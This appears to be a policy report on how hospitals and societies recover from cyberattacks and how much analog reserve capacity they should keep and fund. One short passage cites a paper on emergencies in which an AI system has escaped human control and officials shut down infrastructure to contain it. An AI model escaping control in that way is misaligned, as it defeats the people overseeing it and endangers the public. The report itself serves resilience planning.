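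Investigating a cyberattack can delay repairs. After attackers encrypted systems at a Berlin research center in June 2023, investigators classified many machines as evidence, so technicians couldn't change or reinstall them. This significantly delayed the recovery, according to *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin*. With spare disks, technicians could set the originals aside and rebuild on new ones. Planners should ask the police beforehand whether they would accept that.

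### Persuading partners to reconnect

When an organization is attacked, its partners often disconnect from it to protect themselves, and they decide when to reconnect. A hospital's computers may be working again while its insurers, outside laboratories and suppliers still refuse to connect. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, advises hospitals to map the work that depends on outside systems and decide how to reconnect those systems.

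A partner will probably want to know how the intruder got in, what the victim rebuilt, and whether an outside specialist has confirmed it. If incident responders are fully booked, that confirmation could take weeks. The victim can shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand with its main partners on what evidence they will accept, and by first asking for a limited link, such as one that carries only laboratory results.

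Suppose a hospital has 60 outside connections to restore, and its staff can get two approved each working day. Restoring them all takes six weeks. If the hospital has not ranked them, the link to the blood service could be 50th in line and stay down for five weeks.

Ireland's experience suggests six weeks is optimistic for some links. Radiotherapy staff needed four months to regain consistent access to imaging systems, and used CDs in the meantime. Restoring remote access took five months, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*. Outside engineers often couldn't connect to equipment to fix it, so machines stayed out of use for longer. Four to five months after the attack, one participant in Moore and colleagues' focus groups estimated that digital productivity was still down 30%.

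### Typing the paper back in

A month of paper records is a large job. Suppose an institution wrote 500 records a day for 30 days, and each takes four minutes to type in:

500 records × 30 days = 15,000 records

15,000 records × 4 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 staff hours

Five people working 7.5 hours a day would need about 27 working days, or more than five weeks. Lukaskrankenhaus Neuss, a 537-bed German hospital, lost only a few hours of data in a 2016 attack because its backups were current. It still had a backlog of handwritten records, and its spokesperson expected the return to normal work to take a few months, according to *Cybersecurity of Hospitals*.

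Which records clerks type first matters more than how long the whole job takes. If 10% of the records belong to patients who are still in the hospital or have an appointment soon, the same five people can type those 1,500 records in three days, or 100 hours of work. For everyone else, clerks could type only allergies, medicines and diagnoses and scan the rest. If that takes two minutes a record, the remaining 13,500 take 450 hours instead of 900, but the computer generally can't generate warnings from scanned pages.

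Typing also copies the mistakes already on the paper. If 7% of the records contain wrong data, as in the Chinese sample, 1,050 of the 15,000 have errors before anyone starts typing. Clerks will add more, so they need a clinician to ask about anything unclear. The Joint Commission recommends that hospitals authenticate all transcribed orders. Each entry should show when the event happened, because otherwise a dose from day 3 could look like one from day 31.

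Staff have to redo some work once the computers are running again. When a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network came back online after a 2020 attack, staff had to match each patient's images and documents with the rest of the chart, send the images to the archive by hand, and dictate reports a second time, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. The records of patients who arrived under emergency numbers need particular care. If a clerk merges Mary Byrne's temporary file with another Mary Byrne's record, both women will have a wrong history, and nothing on the screen will show the error.

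### Running both ways at once

During the outage, staff know information is missing, so they ask the patient again or phone the pharmacy. Once the computers are back, staff trust the records, even though a month of history may still be missing. An empty allergy box then looks as if the patient has no allergies. The return to computers also comes when staff are tired and postponed patients are arriving. No study seems to have measured how many patients are harmed during the return, so the case for treating it as equal in risk to the outage rests on reasoning about how errors happen.

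The Joint Commission's alert describes a patient who started the blood thinner warfarin while the records system was down. Staff got no computer warning that another of the patient's medicines strengthened warfarin's effect, laboratory results were slow, and the patient bled internally. The same thing could happen a week after the computers return if nobody has typed in a medicine that a patient started during the outage. A record with paper notes still to be entered should therefore carry a warning on its first screen until a clerk removes it.

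For a few days, staff may need to keep paper and computer records side by side. This catches problems such as a laboratory link that has silently failed, but it doubles the writing. At 500 records a day and four minutes each, three days of overlap takes 100 staff hours. Managers should set an end date and name one version that staff must follow when the two differ. Until staff switch back to computers, that should be the paper version, because it covers the whole month.

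Some patients are missing from both the paper and the electronic records. "We don't know what wasn't done," a maternity worker told Moore and colleagues, explaining that staff could not be sure they had found everyone who needed to be seen. Hospitals can find some of these patients by comparing referrals from family doctors, who keep their own records, with the appointments that patients had.

Wards should restock their downtime kits before switching back to computers, while staff still remember which forms ran out first, and in case a second problem occurs, as it did at the St. Louis transit agency.

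## Deciding how much reserve a society needs and who pays

A hospital stocks downtime kits for its own outages, but a health ministry also has to plan for the patients that hospital sends elsewhere and for several hospitals going down at once. Institutions left to decide for themselves will therefore usually keep less reserve than the country needs. A country can keep reserve capacity inside each institution, in regional pools that institutions share, or in national guarantees that cover everyone, such as a right to pay in cash.

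### Why institutions keep too little

Suppose a full fallback for one hospital, with drills, supplies and extra trained staff, costs $2 million a year. The chance of a long outage in any year is 5%. When one comes, the reserve saves the hospital $30 million in lost income and saves the hospitals around it $15 million in overtime and canceled operations:

Worth to the hospital = 5% × $30 million = $1.5 million a year

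Worth to everyone = 5% × $45 million = $2.25 million a year

A careful finance director would turn this down because it costs $500,000 a year more than the hospital gets back. But the region as a whole would be $250,000 a year better off with it. If the neighbors, or a government acting for them, paid the hospital between $500,000 and $750,000 a year, no one would be worse off.

The hospital would buy the reserve on its own initiative only if the yearly chance of an outage were above 6.7% ($2 million ÷ $30 million). For the region, the reserve is worth buying above 4.4% ($2 million ÷ $45 million). If outages have risen by two-thirds, the high estimate for this autumn, the 5% chance becomes 8.3% and the reserve would be worth buying for the hospital alone. But nobody has confirmed that estimate, and the hospital's board would have to believe it.

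The calculation leaves out the benefit to patients. The Medicare study implies about one extra death per attack among patients already in the hospital. If the reserve prevented that death, and a planner valued preventing it at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport regulators use, the reserve would be worth another $650,000 a year. None of that would appear in the hospital's accounts. Nobody knows whether a reserve does prevent such deaths, so the figure supports studying that question more than it supports a particular budget.

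Some hospitals can't afford a reserve even when it would save them money in the long run. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the US health department in June 2026 that most rural hospitals run at a loss. Its *Request for Information* (2026) gives the example of St. Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, which had other money troubles and closed after a 14-week computer shutdown stopped it from sending claims to insurers. A hospital in that position can't spend $2 million this year to guard against a loss that comes, on average, once in 20 years.

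Other industries seem to be no better prepared. Telenor's *Only half of Nordic businesses say they are prepared to maintain operations* reports that, of 2,427 business leaders surveyed in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, only half said their organization was well prepared to keep critical operations going in a serious digital disruption. Telenor is a telecom company and has an interest in customers being worried, but the leaders were rating their own organizations, and people usually rate themselves too highly. The governments of these countries also take preparedness more seriously than most.

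### Reserves inside each institution

In the first hours, before outside help can arrive, an institution can rely only on its own reserve. The operator generally pays for it. CI Fortify, the British bank rules and the Joint Commission's readiness program all call for operators to prepare but seem to provide no funding.

Staff tire after a week or two of working by hand, and forms can't replace records that nobody copied. Ministries also have trouble judging the reserve, because they can collect plans much more easily than they can check them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on firms that depend on AI systems, sets a strict standard that would suit hospitals as well. It counts a fallback as a safeguard only if the firm has staffed it, kept the necessary skills and exercised it often. If the firm has dismantled the manual process, the paper calls the fallback "fictional."

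A ministry that applied this rule could find that it has far less reserve than it thought. Suppose 95 of 100 hospitals submit a plan, but only 30 have run a ward on paper for a full shift in the past year. The ministry would count 30 hospitals as having a reserve, even though its spreadsheet lists 95.

### Regional reserves

A region can share spare beds, people and equipment, and beds are the most expensive. At an assumed $1,000 a day for a staffed bed, keeping 20 empty costs $7.3 million a year, although they are also useful in a flu epidemic.

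Shared specialists cost less because they have other jobs. In 2020, Vermont's governor sent a National Guard cyber team to help the University of Vermont's hospitals check their computers after a cyberattack. But part-time soldiers with computer skills often have civilian jobs in computing, perhaps at an institution under attack the same week.

The most ambitious shared equipment is a hospital computer system on a truck. A team at the University of California San Diego built it with money from ARPA-H, a US health research agency. *CRASHCART*, by Bar-Yossef, Subramanyam and colleagues, describes the system, which does not connect to the hospital's own network. A satellite dish and a cellular modem outside the building provide an internet connection. A pair of antennas passes the signal through a window, and a private cellular network carries it to laptops and phones inside. The kit includes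 an electronic record system, printers for wristbands and labels, portable laboratory equipment, an ultrasound scanner and six wireless patient monitors.

Setting it up took 42 minutes in a test at the university's simulation center, according to UC San Diego. At a drill in a small rural hospital, staff had a network running for a 20-bed emergency department in 33 minutes and 54 seconds, according to ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses*. Neither time includes the drive, and the team says it aims to reach and equip a hospital within several hours, so a hospital would still need its own paper routine for the first shift.

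The system is a prototype that serves an emergency department and leaves the wards upstairs on paper. It can't take X-rays yet. Its record system is a test version filled with invented patients, so a doctor could write new notes but couldn't look up a patient's old allergy. Bar-Yossef and colleagues hope to connect it to a hospital's real records, but call that purely hypothetical for now. They expect staff to do better with an unfamiliar version of an electronic record than with paper charts, but they haven't tested this. The system also needs the internet, so it would be little help in an attack on phone companies.

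UC San Diego received $9.5 million from ARPA-H for its wider work on hospital ransomware. That paid for research. A fleet would need somebody to pay for storage, updates and crews every year, and there seems to be no published price for a kit. Suppose one costs $1 million a year, with its crew, and ten hospitals share it. Each pays $100,000, a twentieth of the cost of the full reserve above, though for much less protection. If each hospital has a 5% yearly chance of a three-week outage, the region will need the kit about once every two years. When a hospital calls for it, the chance that one of the other nine already has it is small:

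9 hospitals × 5% × (3 ÷ 52) ≈ 2.6%

### When the neighbors are down too

The 2.6% figure holds only if the outages are unrelated. If all ten hospitals rent their record system from the same supplier and that supplier fails, only one of them gets the kit.

Spare hospital beds run out in the same way. Suppose five hospitals each have 200 beds and 180 patients. If an attack leaves one hospital able to care for only 60% of its patients, it has to move 72 of them, and the other four hospitals have 80 free beds between them. If the attack does the same to two hospitals, 144 patients need places but the other three hospitals have only 60 free beds, so 84 patients are left without one.

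Keeping 84 more staffed beds empty would cost about $31 million a year at the price above. Better fallbacks inside the hospitals would meet most of the same need. If each hospital could keep 80% of its patients while working on paper, an attack on two would displace 72 patients, 12 more than the free beds could take, and postponing some planned operations could cover the rest. Five fallbacks at $2 million each would cost $10 million. These prices are invented, but at other prices it would probably still be true that institutions in a region can't borrow capacity from each other when they all need it on the same day, so each has to keep some of its own.

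Attackers can now cause such days on purpose. On October 11 and 12, 2026, they changed the defrosting settings on refrigeration equipment at about 700 shops in France, according to Teige (2026), in *The Nordic Tighten Cyber Defences*, a newsletter. A shop that planned to move its frozen food to another branch may have found that branch's freezers thawing too. According to *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), a widespread digital attack is easier to carry out than a widespread physical one, partly because attackers can strike an immense number of systems at once, from a distance and with little exposure.

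Governments might also cause a widespread outage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses emergencies in which officials would restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system that had escaped human control. Every region would then face shortages at the same time. According to the paper, the public can't tell whether existing plans would work in an outage on that scale.

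Varied systems and shared warnings are two cheap measures that help with simultaneous outages. PCAST regards the patchwork of American infrastructure as a possible source of resilience, provided that operators design and run it with failures in mind. A ministry drawing up mutual-aid agreements could apply this by pairing hospitals that use different record systems. Warnings, unlike hospital beds, don't run out when many institutions need them. Teige reports that news of the French attack helped Finland limit the damage to its refrigeration. On November 30, authorities from eight Nordic and Baltic countries met in Copenhagen to plan a shared warning system, which they have yet to build.

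### National guarantees

Some reserves only work if the whole country takes part. A household's emergency cash is worthless if no shop will take it.

Since July 1, 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash, with certain exceptions, according to the Riksbank. *Angst vor Blackout und Krieg* (Bachner, 2026) links the comeback of cash to fear of blackouts and war. An official Swedish inquiry also recommended that public services always take cash, but the government left parts of the inquiry's proposals out of its bill, according to Cash Matters, a pro-cash campaign. People also need to be able to get cash, and the Riksbank wants regulators to stop counting withdrawal points that serve only certain banks' customers, keep unreasonable hours or can't supply enough notes.

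Norway has also strengthened the right to pay in cash, and plans to fine businesses that break the rules willfully or negligently. The justice minister at the time called cash "an important emergency preparedness for society," according to Finextra's *Norway's cashless economy drive halted by new cash payment rules*. Authorities in the Baltic states are working on card payments too, hardening payment systems against power and telecom outages, according to Thiffault (2026) in *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*.

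Finland pays for its emergency stockpiles mainly through a fee on electricity. Its National Emergency Supply Agency manages a fund of about €2 billion, most of it held in stockpiles. The fee will bring in about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, according to the agency's *Funding*. The agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026) explains that the fee fell mostly on fossil fuels until a law that took effect on April 1, 2026 shifted it to electricity. The rate on electricity rose from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the grid company Caruna's *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*. A household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year now pays €4.25 a year before sales tax, up from 65 cents. The 2027 revenue comes to about €16 per person in Finland.

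A small fee that everyone pays suits a reserve that protects everyone, and it doesn't depend on each year's budget negotiations. But its revenue can still shrink. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025), published before the increase, found that the fee's annual revenue had almost halved since the early 2000s after inflation. The auditors also found that the fund had been paying other agencies' bills, including salaries at the national cyber security center. They questioned whether it should support Virve, the authorities' radio network, without further consideration. Hospitals need a radio network that works when the phones fail, but if the emergency fund pays for ordinary running costs, the government will overestimate its reserve.

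In 2025 Norway's government promised more than 100 preparedness measures, including a legal requirement for every municipality to have an emergency preparedness committee (Norwegian Government's *White paper on total preparedness*). Parliament decides on funding for the measures each year, through the annual budget. The committees are cheap, and they may be the most useful of the measures for cyberattacks, because someone in each town has to know which clinic and which water plant are counting on the same electricians.

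#### A right to service without a computer

European campaigners want a broader guarantee that people can deal with public offices, banks and railways without going online. The European Union aims to have all public services online by 2030. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *What’s behind the EU’s digitalisation push?* that compulsory digital tools create a chokepoint where the state could switch off access to essential services. An attacker could presumably use the same chokepoint.

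In May 2024 the German group Digitalcourage started a petition to add a right to use basic services without being forced to go digital to the constitution, after the postal and railway companies pushed customers toward their apps (EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right*). Members of the European Parliament from three party groups spoke at the launch of a similar "Right to Offline" campaign, where a literacy student, Marthe Diomande, described the panic of being sent to a bank terminal with everyone watching (AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined the launch of the Right to Offline campaign*). Luxembourg's government has a national action plan that includes keeping analog routes and human support (Zesummen Digital's *Maintaining a non-digital alternative*).

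The case for these rights rests on fairness. *The Right to Stay Offline in the Age of Digital Transformation* (Dao, 2026) bases them on autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, with older people especially in mind. They also provide a valuable reserve for cyberattacks, because staff do the work by hand every day. For example, if two clerks at a town counter together cost $120,000 a year and serve 20 people a day, or about 5,000 a year, each visit costs $24, and the town has two people who are used to taking applications face to face.

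A right to non-digital service adds less fallback capacity than it appears to if the clerk types each application into the same system that residents use at home. The towns that depended on Südwestfalen-IT had town halls and staff but still couldn't register a car. The right would only work as a fallback if the law also required offices to take applications, give dated receipts and make urgent payments while the network is down. None of the campaigns above seems to ask for that.

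### What to pay for first

Most people who work on this agree that institutions need both prevention and fallbacks. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) calls the two complementary and argues that formal reasoning, rather than intuition, should set the balance. The hospital from the start of this section can serve as a simple example. Suppose basic security measures cost $400,000 a year and halve the chance of an outage to 2.5%, while a small kit of forms, phone lists and short drills costs $300,000 and saves a third as much as the full reserve. Preventing an outage saves at least as much as the reserve would have saved during one.

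| Option | Yearly cost | Worth to the hospital | Worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reserve, no new security | $2 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million |
| Basic security | $400,000 | At least $750,000 | At least $1.13 million |
| Full reserve on top of basic security | $2 million | $750,000 | $1.13 million |
| Small kit on top of basic security | $300,000 | $250,000 | $375,000 |

On these figures, basic security should come first. It halves the chance of an outage, so the full reserve is no longer worth its cost. The small kit is still worth having for the region, but the hospital would turn it down unless somebody else contributed at least $50,000 a year. If attacks then doubled, the chance of an outage would return to 5% and the full reserve would again be worth its cost to the region. The case for putting basic security first is therefore fairly robust, but the right size of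 the reserve depends on the attack rate, which may have changed a lot since the summer.

FDD would also put basic security first, by making a set of basic protections a condition of taking part in Medicare and offering grants to small hospitals. It argues against making hospitals maintain redundant technology, such as a second clearinghouse, because switching can take weeks to months. Instead, it would identify the companies that everyone depends on and make sure they can keep a minimum service going. That would work well in an attack like the one on Change Healthcare, where one reserve could have served thousands of hospitals, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose own network is down.

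Preventive measures also vary in effectiveness more than their supporters sometimes admit. FDD's evidence that hospitals underinvest includes the claim that most spend less than 10% of their computer budgets on security, which seems to come from a 2015 press release. Spending more would not help if the money went to ineffective measures. UC San Diego sent nearly 20,000 of its health employees ten fake phishing emails over eight months and found that people who had recently done the usual security training were no better at spotting them. The researchers recommend two-step logins and password managers instead. A planner deciding between drills and prevention should compare drills with specific preventive measures.

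#### Waiting for AI to fix the flaws

ARPA-H is also funding a very different approach through its UPGRADE program, which will invest more than $50 million in tools for defending hospital systems, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *ARPA-H Announces Program to Automate Cybersecurity in Healthcare*. The agency wants software that finds and fixes flaws without waiting for a technician. If that software lets defenders patch faster than attackers break in, fewer hospitals will need a fallback. The approach is especially attractive for small hospitals, which often have nobody to install fixes.

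The prospect of better patching tools justifies continued funding for UPGRADE, but it is a poor reason to postpone buying paper forms. Many of the autumn's attackers used old passwords and missing login checks, and patching a flaw doesn't stop someone with a stolen password. Some medical devices are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes, and taking a machine out of service to update it disrupts care. A tool that can change devices in a thousand hospitals could also disrupt many of them at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to its customers. PCAST describes how, after each failure, people strengthen the part that broke, trust it more, and make more services depend on it. A paper kit bought now will be worn out in a few years anyway, and by then it should be clearer whether the patching tools have made it unnecessary.

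Isolated digital backups are the strongest alternative to paper because they are faster and keep some of the automatic checks. But if most hospitals in a country buy the same backup product, one flaw could disable the backups at all of them. A single hospital wouldn't notice this risk, and paper doesn't have it. CRASHCART's designers hope to support four record systems that together cover about 88% of US hospitals, which would make the kit more useful but would also tie it to the four companies that make those systems.

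#### The objections to analog reserves

Analog work is slow and full of mistakes, as the Ascension nurses' accounts show. Bar-Yossef and colleagues report that a blood result can take eight hours during an attack, three to four times as long as usual. The sensible comparison is with having no blood results at all. In the earlier laboratory example, handling only the urgent results on paper took about half the staff time of a normal day. The delays and mistakes are a strong argument against running a whole hospital on paper or skipping the second check on dangerous drugs, but a weak one against maintaining a minimum service level.

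Reserves that nobody uses decay. To prevent this, Finland keeps its stockpiles of goods inside normal supply chains and buys only what it could sell (National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*). A depot that holds six weeks' supply of bleach and ships the oldest first never has any that is more than six weeks old. Skills are harder to keep fresh this way. A yearly eight-hour drill in working on paper costs $320,000 in wages for 1,000 nurses at $40 an hour, and a ministry that funds reserves should pay for these drills before cupboards. Cash laws and staffed counters also help because they keep some of the skills in daily use.

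The last objection is that spending on reserves takes money from prevention. This can be true in a small hospital where the same person runs the firewall and writes the downtime plan. Elsewhere it is less true, because a paper fallback mostly uses the time of nurses and clerks, not security engineers. Prevention may be the better default anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one group of resilience measures by their ability to keep critical functions going during a shock, yet its examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks include two-step logins and regular checks for weaknesses, which both aim to keep attackers out. Funding reserves with outside money, from a fee like Finland's, would avoid most of the competition between reserves and prevention.

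### How large the reserve should be

There seems to be no official or scholarly estimate of how much reserve capacity any country needs for cyber outages.

PCAST supplied the right form for a reserve target when it asked each industry to promise that "no more than X people" would be without a given service for "more than Y days," but it left X and Y blank. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI-related risks and how well it can cope. A country could use them to see whether it was improving, but not to decide when it had enough reserve. Finland's auditors wrote that the country still had to work out what its preparedness would cost, and that nobody knew how much companies were spending on it themselves.

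Sweden comes closest to estimating the cost of such a reserve, but its estimates are for war. In 2022 its civil contingencies agency, MSB, put the cost of a strong enough civil defense at up to SEK 27 billion a year, or about SEK 2,500 per person, from 2026 to 2030 (*Civilt försvar mot 2030* (2022)). A first estimate for stockpiles and standby production alone was about SEK 7.6 billion a year (MSB's *Stora utvecklingsbehov för det civila försvaret mot 2030*). MSB later offered the government options of SEK 10, 15 and 20 billion a year, and its head said that gaps would remain even at 20 billion (Nordic Defence Sector's *MSB submits report on priorities in civil defense*).

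The government chose to spend less, SEK 37.5 billion for 2025 to 2030, or 6.25 billion a year (Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Högre förmåga i det civila försvaret* (2025)). It later announced SEK 11.8 billion for 2026 to 2028, for medical stockpiles, shelters, food reserves and local preparedness (Swedish Ministry of Defence's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025)). Even if all of that were additional, the average for 2025 to 2030 would be about 8.2 billion a year, still below MSB's cheapest option.

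None of these sums can stand in for a cyber estimate. Sweden sizes its civil defense for an armed attack, so the money pays for shelters, which don't help a hospital without its records. It doesn't obviously pay for what an outage uses up, such as people who can run a laboratory on paper, and a country could meet the whole SEK 27 billion target and still have only one water operator per town.

In the illustrative country from earlier, about 30 institutions are on fallback in an ordinary week and 70 when a shared supplier fails. If each needs ten outside helpers, the country needs roughly 300 people on call for an ordinary week and 700 for a supplier failure. At an assumed $5,000 a year each for training and a retainer, that costs $1.5 million or $3.5 million a year. The extra $2 million pays for 400 people whom the country may need for two weeks in a year, or not at all. Whether to pay it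 is a political decision, and a government that sets values for PCAST's X and Y has already made it. Someone should also check that the 700 helpers don't already work for the 70 affected institutions.
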